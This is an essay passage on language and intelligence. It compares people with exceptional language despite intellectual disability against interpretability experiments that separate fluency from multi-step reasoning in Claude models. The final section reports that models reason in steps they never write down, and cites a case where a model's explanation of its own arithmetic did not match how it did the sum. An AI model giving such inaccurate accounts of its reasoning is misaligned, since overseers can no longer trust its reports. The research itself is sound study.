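Piantadosi and Hill answer that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. A widow, for example, is a woman whose spouse has died, and someone could learn this without meeting one. But a chain of such definitions has to end somewhere, and critics think it has to end with things people have seen and touched.

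### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects that assumption. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental images. He takes an early version of the idea from Avicenna, an eleventh-century philosopher, who imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought this man would still know he existed.

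Chalmers's pure thinker begins with arithmetic and might go on to prove there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers finds no good reason to think it impossible. People may need sight to fully grasp the concept of red, but it's much less plausible that they need it for the concept of two. The pure thinker could also wonder what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully understand redness or dancing. It arguably could not think about Barack Obama the way people do either, because it has no connection to him.

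A language model is more like a pure thinker that can also read and write. If such a being reads that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can start to think about him, because other people's use of his name traces back to him. Most people's thoughts about Napoleon depend on the same kind of chain of use. This reply also applies to the octopus, since the islanders' word "bear" traces back to bears. Its understanding of "red" would still be partial, like that of someone who had read everything about colour but lived in a black-and-white room.

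Chalmers also cites evidence that senses make less difference to models than one might expect. Models trained only on text represent the relations between colours much as models that also process images do. On exams such as those for law school, GPT-4 scored about the same whether or not it could process images. He expects powerful models with the same information to do equally well on text tasks, whatever form the information came in.

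Contributors to a 2025 symposium, *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, found clearer limits. Anna Ivanova reported that language models were consistently weak in physical and spatial knowledge but did surprisingly well on social concepts. Sean Trott found that training on text made a model somewhat sensitive to characters' false beliefs, but less sensitive than most people are. Newer models are far more capable, but many are no longer trained on text alone.

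Chalmers removes an objection to the view that language builds intellect, but he doesn't establish it. His pure thinker can already think before it learns a language, so the possibility of such a thinker doesn't show that language gives anyone the ability to think.

### Training a system without language

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material, using wordless versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to match the intelligence of animals but to struggle with analogies, understanding other minds and the wide range of skills that people learn for reasons other than survival. Rothschild gives examples of systems that would prove him wrong. One is trained on video without language and continues new videos in ways that require a good grasp of causes, people and numbers.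 Another learns unfamiliar games as quickly as people do.

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes a small experiment of this kind with agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. The agents typically struggled to learn about relations and causes, but did much better when they also had to predict explanations in words. However, an explanation can direct an agent to exactly the feature it needs to notice. The experiment therefore shows that useful hints help, but leaves open whether a large body of ordinary language would produce general intellect.

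*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared networks trained to fill gaps in text with networks trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. Every text network scored at least 0.23 for how well its activity matched the brain's responses to language, and no protein network scored above 0.03. The training material clearly affected this score, but the score doesn't measure reasoning. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) cites work in which researchers adapted networks trained on text to tasks without language by training new input and output layers. Those networks had apparently learnt something useful beyond language, but this doesn't show that only language could have taught it.

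Systems that learn from video have also made progress. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video and then learnt about robot actions from fewer than 62 more hours. Another system plans in sequences of images and does better on spatial tasks than systems that plan in text. These results fit the prediction by Lupyan and his co-authors, since animals can also control their bodies and find their way around. In a note added in May 2026, Rothschild says that systems such as V-JEPA 2 would not significantly change his argument.

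Google's video generator Veo 3 seems a more serious challenge, though it can't show what a system would learn without language. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) analysed 18,384 of its videos and found that it could solve mazes, complete symmetrical patterns and do many other visual tasks that nobody had trained it to do. But people give Veo 3 its tasks in writing, and *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) describes the training data of current video models as obviously contaminated with language.

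None of these studies makes the full comparison, which would be difficult to design. Researchers would have to explain each task to a system that can't understand instructions. They would also have to give both systems the same information about the world, or the one trained on text might do better simply because it had more information.

### Learning with language and thinking without it

If the view is right, language and intellect could be separable in adults even though those adults could not have developed a full intellect without language. For example, S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, may have used language to develop some of their ability to reason, then kept that ability when they lost their language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten think the brain's processing of grammar and speech sounds becomes specialised with practice, so they expect to find separate brain areas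 for it in adults. They also point out that people with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty understanding other minds. If deaf people who never learnt a language do have this difficulty, language may be necessary for acquiring the ability but not for keeping it.

If this view is right, a language model's fluency is evidence of general intellect because of how the model acquired it. A model that learnt to converse well on every subject by predicting text would probably have learnt to reason along the way, even if some other machine could converse without reasoning. That inference would be weaker for a small model that had learnt little beyond grammar. It would also be weaker if some people learn to speak fluently without developing much general intellect.

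## Whether people can speak fluently without matching intellect

Psychologists have described a few people with intellectual disabilities who speak far better than expected from their test results. If any of them could hold a demanding conversation on any subject without being able to reason, a language model's conversation would be much weaker evidence of intellect.

The studies use two kinds of score, IQ and mental age. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and only about 2% of people score below 70. A 30-year-old woman with a mental age of five does as well on the test as an average five-year-old. Neither score measures how soon a stranger would notice the disability in conversation. Nobody seems to have timed that, so it can only be estimated from transcripts and test results.

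### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome lack a small piece of chromosome 7. According to *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (2026), the condition occurs in about one in 7,500 births. The average IQ is around 60, but scores range from 20 to 106, so a fluent speaker with the syndrome may have no intellectual disability.

In 1988, Ursula Bellugi and colleagues made the syndrome famous by describing three young people aged 11 to 16. Rondal (1998), in *Cases of Exceptional Language in Mental Retardation and Down Syndrome*, lists their IQs as 49, 50 and 54. The three pronounced words correctly, used advanced grammar and understood as many words as children of 9 to 12. People with the syndrome are much worse at spatial tasks, such as copying a design, than at language. Many researchers took this contrast as evidence that language is a separate faculty.

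Later researchers questioned the comparisons behind this claim. *Narrative microstructure and macrostructure in adolescents with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome* (2025) explains that comparisons with Down syndrome had exaggerated the strength of grammar in Williams syndrome. People with Down syndrome have particular trouble with grammar, so most other people with the same IQ would seem gifted at it by comparison. Comparing people with Williams syndrome to younger children of the same mental age is more informative.

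The language of people with Williams syndrome looks much less exceptional when it is compared with their mental age or nonverbal ability. *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (Bates, 1997) reports that older children and adolescents with the syndrome perform very close to their mental age on most language tests. *Language abilities in Williams syndrome* (Brock, 2007) reviewed the research and found little evidence that their grammar, pronunciation or conversational skill was better than their nonverbal ability would predict. Many nonverbal tests require spatial skill, their greatest weakness, which if anything should have made their language look better by comparison.

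Vocabulary is a partial exception. In *Impaired Spatial Category Representations in Williams Syndrome* (2016), a group with Williams syndrome knew more words than typical seven-year-olds, but did only as well as five- and six-year-olds on a version of Raven's matrices. Teenagers and adults have had many more years than a five-year-old to learn words, which may explain some of this gap. Brock, Jarrold and colleagues (2007), in *Do children with Williams syndrome really have good vocabulary knowledge?*, also warn that comparing scores on language and reasoning tests raises many statistical difficulties.

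The early impression of fluency was partly right. *Williams syndrome* (2015), a paper on speech movements, cites a study of conversations with 43 school-age children, 84% of whom had fluent, articulate speech. Bates adds that their talk is often more colourful than that of others with the same mental age. Their formal competence is therefore good enough for fluent speech, though usually not beyond their mental age, and their functional competence is limited. A talkative teenager with the syndrome might get through five minutes of the small talk that filled most of the Turing test games, but questions requiring several steps of reasoning would probably reveal the teenager's limits within a few turns.

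### Christopher

Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, lives in sheltered accommodation because he can't look after himself. He struggles to do up buttons and often gets lost. He can also read, write, speak and translate more than 20 languages, with varying fluency. On holiday in Mallorca, he interpreted between German and Spanish for other tourists.

The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli began working with him in 1990. Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, in *The Signs of a Savant*, give these scores, for which the average is always 100:

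| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Matching English words to pictures | 121 |
| The same in German, French and Spanish | 114, 110 and 89 |
| Wechsler test, verbal part | 89 at age 13, 98 at age 27 |
| Raven's matrices | 75 at age 14, 76 at age 32 |
| Wechsler test, nonverbal part | 42 at age 13, 52 at age 27 |
| Drawing a man | 40 at age 14, 63 at age 32 |

His English grammar is normal. For *Linguistic modularity?* (1991), Smith and Tsimpli asked him to choose the pictures that matched sentences such as "The cat the cow chases is black". He made only two mistakes, both when he was hurrying.

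In his other languages, he learns words and their endings quickly but has trouble with syntax, the rules for arranging words into sentences. In Spanish, for example, Smith and Tsimpli found that he consistently misjudged "Quién dijo que leyó el libro?", which means "Who did she say read the book?" The Spanish sentence includes a word for "that", which would make the English sentence ungrammatical. He had similar difficulty with British Sign Language. In *The effects of modality on BSL development in an exceptional learner*, Morgan, Smith and colleagues (2002) report that his memory for single signs matched that of several of the 40 students they taught for comparison, but he understood signed sentences significantly less well than the students did.

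Christopher's translations can be nonsense. He turned a Swedish sentence about a cat purring on a girl's lap into "The cat spins in her knee". The Hindi word *magar* can mean "but" or "crocodile", and he chose "but" in a story about a crocodile. He translated word by word and did not seem to mind when the result made no sense. When Smith and Tsimpli asked him to think about a whole passage first, he became distressed and said he couldn't.

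Christopher seems to have known the words here without thinking much about what they meant, but he did much better in English. Smith and Tsimpli gave him 35 short dialogues, each followed by a question. In one, John offers Mary coffee and she replies that it would keep her awake. Christopher correctly answered that she had not accepted it. In another, Michael says he won't be able to play if George comes, and Fred says George is coming. Christopher worked out that Michael would not be able to play. He got nearly all of the questions right, and his few mistakes were on trick questions where the researchers had switched the names.

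So he can reason, at least in short problems in English. He scores lowest on tests that involve drawing or handling shapes, and he has poor eyesight, difficulty planning movements and severe trouble with spatial tasks. Bates suggests that he may have normal language and a severe visual and spatial impairment. That can't be the whole explanation, because he also has trouble understanding pretend play and fails some tests of whether he can tell that another person has a false belief. But the visual and spatial impairment still makes him a poor example of language without intellect.

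He doesn't converse fluently either. When Smith asked him how a tape recorder worked, he said "Dunno", and when Smith asked what the people on his Spanish cassettes talked about, he said "Food, mainly". He says more about languages, but repeats himself and uses phrases that sound memorised from textbooks. A stranger would probably notice something unusual within a minute or two. But the stranger could learn little from such short answers about how well he reasons, and could easily underestimate him.

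### Hydrocephalus, Laura and Françoise

Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain. From 1962 onwards, several research groups described children with the condition who spoke clearly, learnt words well and used complex sentences despite severely impaired cognitive development. What they said often made little sense. Researchers came to call this "cocktail party syndrome", because the children were sociable and talkative but their conversation was empty. They had good formal competence but poor functional competence. Someone who only exchanged pleasantries with such a child might not notice the impairment, but anyone who followed what the child was saying would probably notice it within minutes.

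Bates says hydrocephalus is the expected cause of Christopher's disabilities and those of two other well-known cases, Laura and D.H. Jeni Yamada described Laura in a 1990 book and argued that the case showed that language is an independent ability. In his survey, Rondal compares these cases with that of Françoise, a French-speaking woman with Down syndrome whom he studied himself.

| Person | Age | IQ | Form of language | Use of language |
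|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 16 | 41 | Advanced grammar when speaking, but limited understanding of grammar; vocabulary of a six-year-old or younger | Trouble with meaning, with suiting speech to the situation and with connected talk |
| D.H. | Adolescent | 35 | Complex grammar and a large vocabulary | Used the standard devices of conversation |
| Françoise | 32 | 60–64 nonverbal, 70–71 verbal | Virtually normal grammar; somewhat limited vocabulary | Virtually normal conversation, but weak use of logical connectives |

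Laura's formal competence was only partial, since she spoke in more complex sentences than she could reliably understand. Her functional competence was poor. Her problems showed in what she said as well as in her test results, so a listener would probably have noticed them after a few questions.

D.H. has the lowest IQ in the table and is a stronger candidate. Cromer, who studied D.H., reported normal use of conversational devices, but these are mostly manners, such as taking turns and responding suitably. Someone can have these manners and still be unable to explain a fault or weigh up a decision, so D.H. had at most part of functional competence. A polite chat might have hidden the disability for several minutes, but requests for explanations would probably have revealed it much sooner.

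Françoise, a woman with Down syndrome, comes closest to fluent conversation without matching intellect. At age four, she spoke only one word. As an adult, she spoke about 200 words a minute, like most adults, whereas other adults with Down syndrome speak 37 to 71. Her longest sentence had 50 words. She kept to the topic, cleared up misunderstandings and made polite, indirect requests. She could also spot a grammatical sentence that made no sense and correct it. Her nonverbal mental age, however, was five years and eight months.

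Her formal competence was almost fully intact, as was much of the social side of her functional competence. But Rondal found that she tended to use words such as "but", "although" and "thus" as loose links between sentences rather than to mark how one idea followed from another. A stranger might have chatted with her about her family on the telephone for half an hour without guessing her test scores. An examiner who kept asking her to justify her answers would probably have noticed her difficulties within minutes. A typed test would also have revealed them quickly, because her spelling, punctuation and written grammar were poor.

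### How much intellect grammar requires

Smith and Tsimpli concluded from Christopher and people with Williams syndrome that language has no "cognitive prerequisites", meaning that a child needs no particular level of general ability to learn it. Bates replies that ordinary children learn most of their grammar between about one and a half and three, so grammar can't require more general ability than a three-year-old has. People such as Françoise and Christopher have mental ages of five or more, so their mastery of grammar doesn't show that it requires no general ability. Bates compares them to a carpenter who can build a two-storey house with only a hammer and a handsaw, given enough time.

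Someone who learned grammar without the abilities of a two-year-old would refute Bates. The closest case in Rondal's survey is a boy called Antony, who at six had advanced grammar and a mental age of two years and nine months. That mental age is still within the range in which ordinary children learn grammar. Bates adds that children with Williams syndrome don't begin to use grammar until their vocabulary and general abilities are like those of a typical two-year-old.

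Rondal has a good answer to part of this, which is that many people with Down syndrome have a mental age of four or five and never master grammar, despite years of teaching. If that mental age were enough to master grammar, they should all speak like Françoise. If children take until nine or ten to master the hardest constructions, then Françoise's grammar is well ahead of her mental age. Either way, she must have something that others with the same general ability lack, and Rondal thinks it is a specific ability for grammar.

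Both arguments can be right, because Bates is discussing what is necessary for grammar and Rondal what is sufficient. A child may need some general ability to learn grammar, but also something else. Françoise's grammar and Christopher's vocabulary show that either ability can develop well beyond nonverbal reasoning. These cases don't show that either can develop with no reasoning at all, since even a five-year-old can do simple reasoning, such as working out who broke a vase.

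### The case nobody has found

The clearest case of fluency without intellect would be someone who could keep up with other adults in demanding conversation on any subject but did badly on every other kind of new problem. None of the people described here fits. Françoise and D.H. conversed well in some ways, but neither case report shows adult-level reasoning in conversation. Christopher reasoned well in the short dialogues, but that counts as evidence of intellect.

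The absence of such a person is only weak evidence that open-ended conversation requires general intellect. Researchers have studied very few fluent speakers in this depth, and they usually found them among people who already had a diagnosis. Someone who talked sensibly about everything would be less likely to take an intelligence test.

This evidence is even weaker when applied to machines. Down syndrome and hydrocephalus affect the whole developing brain, so they are unlikely to leave every ability needed for conversation intact while removing the rest of intellect, but an engineer building a machine isn't constrained in this way. A language model also trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and might use what it has stored in place of some of the reasoning a person would need.

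### Judging people by their speech

People who meet Françoise would probably think she was much more intelligent than other adults with Down syndrome who have the same nonverbal mental age, because she speaks three to five times as fast and in longer sentences. By contrast, Smith and colleagues report that a minor speech defect hid Christopher's early talent for languages and still makes him hard for strangers to understand.

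The English word "dumb" has long meant both "unable to speak" and "stupid". The essay *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* argues that people commonly treat skill with language as a sign of intelligence and a lack of it as a sign of low intelligence, and that this "ruinously injures disabled people". For example, a doctor who judged intelligence by conversation would badly underestimate the two men with severe aphasia who could still discover hidden rules, and might have misjudged the deaf people in São Tomé and Príncipe who had no common language but scored average or above on nonverbal tests.

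The second half of this habit does not follow from the first. Even if everyone who talks well on all subjects is intelligent, many people who don't talk may be intelligent too, just as everyone who wins a marathon is fit but most fit people have never run one.

Wordless tests help, but they can also mislead. Christopher scored as low as 40 when tested on his drawings, partly because he has trouble seeing shapes and controlling his hands. A person who can neither speak nor point reliably may fail both verbal and wordless tests, however much she understands.

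## Whether fluency and reasoning come apart inside language models

Nobody has found a person who converses well on every subject but can't reason. Researchers can try to produce this combination in a language model, because they can record all the activity inside the network, switch off any part, test what the model can still do, and switch the part back on.

Researchers can check whether a model has a separate part for language. People have a brain network for language that is mostly inactive while they reason. Nobody built one into language models, so if a model has one, it must have developed during training.

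### How to find a circuit

Hanna and colleagues looked for such a division by comparing five tasks that need formal competence with five that need functional competence. One formal task is to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and another is to give the plural of a made-up word such as "trult". The functional tasks include naming the capital of France and tracking which object is in which box.

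For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that is enough to do the task. For the sentence about the keys, the search goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and save the signal on every connection.
3. Run the first sentence again, but give one connection its saved signal from the second sentence. If the preference for "are" weakens, that connection matters. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated these effects mathematically.
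4. Rank the connections by their effect. Keep just enough of the top ones to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance while all the others carry the wrong signal.

Performance here means improvement over a model in which every connection carries the wrong signal. If that model scores 0 and the intact model scores 80, the circuit must score at least 68.

The researchers used 500 examples of each task and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the largest their method could handle. On average, the circuit for "are" and "is" contained only 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects contained only 3%.

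### Little overlap, even between grammar tasks

If these models had a language part like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that belong to either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also tested each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the whole model's performance it achieved.

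| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median share of performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap figures are evidence against a separate language part, because two formal circuits overlapped barely more than a formal and a functional circuit did. Closely related tasks overlapped much more, with a figure of 0.43 for naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. The overlap between functional and formal circuits was not simply a result of asking the questions in English, because sums written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal tasks about as much, 0.09 on average.

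The performance figures give some support to a division between formal and functional tasks. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and grouping tasks by which circuits could do them put the formal tasks together. The grouping was clearer with circuits built from whole components or single neurons than with circuits built from connections. But a figure of 0.11 means that a circuit achieved only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so even the formal circuits were far from interchangeable.

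These results have little bearing on difficult reasoning. Naming Paris takes one step, and the researchers left out social reasoning because they needed tasks that fairly small models already did well.

### Removing units and imitating strokes

Other researchers have looked for language units the way neuroscientists look for language areas in the brain. In a 2024 study described by Hanna and colleagues, AlKhamissi and others picked out the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. When they set those units to zero, the models performed worse. Hanna and colleagues object that a few units in these networks are up to 20 times as active as the others in their layer. Such units are likely to stand out in any comparison like this, and a model breaks down without them even if they have nothing to do with language.

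*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammatical agreement lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.3%, while removing the same number at random lowered them by 1.0%. Removing 5% of units produced drops that were closer together, at 15.2% and 12.7%. Some units therefore matter more for grammar than others, but these results don't show that a model could still reason without them.

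The same approach works badly for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including some that also process images. They selected the units most active during mathematics or during reasoning about other minds. Removing the least active units sometimes did more harm than removing the most active ones. Removing the "mathematics" units often damaged reasoning about other minds more than removing the units selected for that reasoning did.

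Attempts to separate one language from another inside models have also had mixed results. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a shared core disrupted every language, while removing the parts most important to one language did narrower damage. But *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search of 17 models for separate English and Chinese neurons, which found a full double dissociation in only five. The neurons assigned to each language depended on how the researchers measured importance. If two languages are this hard to separate inside a model, disagreement among researchers about language and thought is not surprising.

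In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged 11 models to try to reproduce two language disorders that a stroke can cause: Broca's aphasia, which breaks grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, which produces sentences that make no sense. They tested the damaged models on tasks such as telling the story of Cinderella. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, and in the rest the model produced a jumble. A model that tells the story in well-formed sentences that make no sense has kept some formal competence but lost the meaning. However, the researchers used a program that recognises aphasic speech to guide their search, so they have shown that such damage is possible, but not that models have separate parts for grammar and meaning.

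*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaged models had symptoms like those of people with aphasia, but in different proportions and combinations. It concludes that the typical pattern of human aphasia comes from the organisation of the human brain, not from the structure of language. It is therefore risky to use stroke patients to predict what a damaged model will lose.

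### Patterns linked to words

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, separates fluency from reasoning more sharply. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, rather than for a language part or a reasoning part. They then asked what else those patterns do.

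A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each word it holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates, and after the last layer it turns the list into a prediction of the next word. The researchers found the patterns as follows:

1. They took the list of numbers at one layer and calculated how a tiny change to it would affect the final layer, both at that word and at later ones. From this they could work out which words the change would make more likely.
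2. They averaged the result over 1,000 samples of text. In a single sample, a change might favour a word only because of the context, and averaging removes most such effects.
3. This gave them one pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is active, the model is more likely to say "spider" at some point, though it may never do so.

The calculation for layer ℓ is J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)], where h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and word t, t′ is the same word or any later one, and E is the average. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian, so the researchers named the method the Jacobian lens and gave the name J-space to the activity it picks out.

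About 25 J-space patterns are active in the model at a time, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in its activity. They carry meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do this, the model has to identify the animal and then recall its number of legs. The word "spider" doesn't appear in the prompt or the answer, but the model's pattern for it becomes active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left all other activity alone, the answer changed to "6".

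They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken middle step for another of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new step in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the "spider" pattern had merely contained a little of the "8" pattern, so that swapping spider for ant simply put a different number in, both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

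The researchers also captured each middle step with a method that didn't use the lens, then split the result into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, although that part made up only 10 to 15% of the captured activity. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

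### Writing Spanish while answering "French"

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and answered "franc" instead of "peseta" when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

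The same split appeared with eight passages. Answering questions about the language depended on the "Spanish" pattern but writing Spanish didn't, so the model evidently used the fact that the text was Spanish in at least two ways.

The researchers found something similar when a model had to break lines of text at a regular width, which requires tracking how many characters are in each line. No number patterns became active during this task. The patterns did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks.

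These experiments are better evidence of a separation than experiments that damage the model. A damaged model may fail at a task just because the task is hard and any damage would disrupt it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" doesn't make any task harder, and the model still answered sensibly, but about the wrong language.

### Removing the patterns

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed most of the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active patterns at every word, across a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They tested the model on 14 tasks. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero with the heaviest removal.

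| Hardly affected, even by the heaviest removal | Fell well below the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions from memory |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

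The model also still wrote fluently. When it continued ordinary documents, most of its predictions changed little. Where they did change, it tended to write something plausible but generic, because it had lost information it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper.

Without the J-space, the model could still choose a fact from several options or find one in a passage, but it did much worse when it had to produce an answer from memory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, is therefore only partly right to list the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space.

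The model also stayed fluent partly because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers didn't remove a pattern if its word was among the ten that the intact model was most likely to say next. This was reasonable, since they wanted to disrupt the model's reasoning and not its speech. But it left the model many of the patterns it would need to choose its next word, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could speak without them.

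The results don't divide neatly into language and thought, either. Removing the J-space badly impaired translation, which is as linguistic as any task on the list, but spared picking the odd one out, a standard item in intelligence tests. Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing, but they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They even suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive the removal.

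Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. Most people would find it easier to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has than to do a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, yet the damaged model could do only the exam. High scores on such exams are therefore weak evidence that a model can combine two facts.

### A fluent model that can't take two steps

The damaged model shows that fluent, grammatical writing can continue after most multi-step reasoning is lost. This supports the view that language and thought are separate. In one respect it is better evidence than the case of any person with exceptional language, because the researchers could compare the same model with and without its J-space. Christopher, who reads more than 20 languages, had many disabilities from early life, so no similar before-and-after comparison was possible for him.

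The damage also came after training, so the model had learned to write while its ability to reason was intact, like a professor who loses that ability late in life. The J-space was already present in a model that had only learned to predict text, before Anthropic trained it to behave as an assistant. Predicting text was therefore enough to produce the J-space, which fits the view that a learner has to pick up some reasoning to predict what others write.

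Someone who thinks open-ended conversation requires intellect can also accept the result, because the 14 tasks didn't include a long conversation with a determined examiner. A model that can't summarise, draw analogies or combine two facts might do well enough at small talk, but it would probably do badly in that kind of conversation.

The intact model uses fluency and reasoning together. Even ordinary prose gets worse without the J-space, as the generic continuations show. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that Claude is merely fluent, because researchers could find a middle step in the model's reasoning, change it, and predict the new answer.

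It doesn't reveal a separate part for reasoning either. The J-space consists of patterns spread across the same units that do everything else, and the "spider" pattern doesn't itself count legs. The J-space works more like a noticeboard that many parts of the network can read. This may help explain why researchers found so little when they looked for separate sets of connections or units.

### Checks and further tests

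Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired it. According to that theory, most of the brain's work is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to the rest of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache agree that the J-space resembles such a workspace in many ways. They also point out that the brain keeps information in its workspace by looping signals, whereas a language model's signals pass through its layers once for each word.

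They proposed that Anthropic give Claude the tests that psychologists use to tell conscious from automatic processing in people. Whatever these tests show about consciousness, they also bear on reasoning:

- **Bridging a gap.** People can learn automatically that one event goes with another if the two overlap, but they have to be aware of the connection if there is a delay between them. For a model, "violin" at the start of a list might mean that "river" comes at the end. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.
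- **Holding back an answer.** A passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model has to name either the country it suggests or any other country. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier J-space layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it.
- **Patterns in a sequence.** After hearing AAAAB several times, people expect the B, even though A has usually followed A. The sleeping brain still registers the change from A to B, but people need to be conscious to learn the pattern of the whole sequence. Dehaene and Naccache suggest finding out whether a model needs its J-space for this.

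*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Neel Nanda's attempt to repeat part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. Experiments with several languages worked, and swapping the word the model had silently chosen had a weak effect in the right direction. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes. With two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This fits the duller explanation of the spider result, although Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. He still considers the main finding convincing. None of the experiments he lists removed the J-space, so they can't confirm the result that matters most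 here.

In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some patterns in the model are available for many kinds of reasoning. They are less sure that these patterns form a single system. The patterns for arithmetic and for creative writing, for instance, might work separately and share little except that the lens can detect them.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

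Models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The spider experiment shows that a model can have thoughts apart from the text it produces, since the model used a step that it never wrote down. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only "49", but the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. Sonnet 4.5 could even work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" became active, then the one for "seven", but the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

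Recent models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out any steps. Nanda explains that larger and more capable models can solve more of a problem in a single pass through their layers. But each model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before it has to produce a word. To take more steps, it has to write down its intermediate results and read them back.

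The chain of thought is therefore part of the reasoning, but not all of it. The removal experiment supports this. The damaged model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, much as someone who can't multiply 47 by 36 in her head may manage it on paper. A written explanation can also be wrong about how the model got its answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

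Reasoning that a model doesn't write down may still be closely tied to words, since the patterns in the J-space are all linked to words or pieces of words. These words can come from a different language than the one the model is using. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 activated the patterns for the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers replaced these with the patterns for "long" and "longer", it answered with the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may reason in this form because words are all they can produce. People can also move and draw, and they often think in images.

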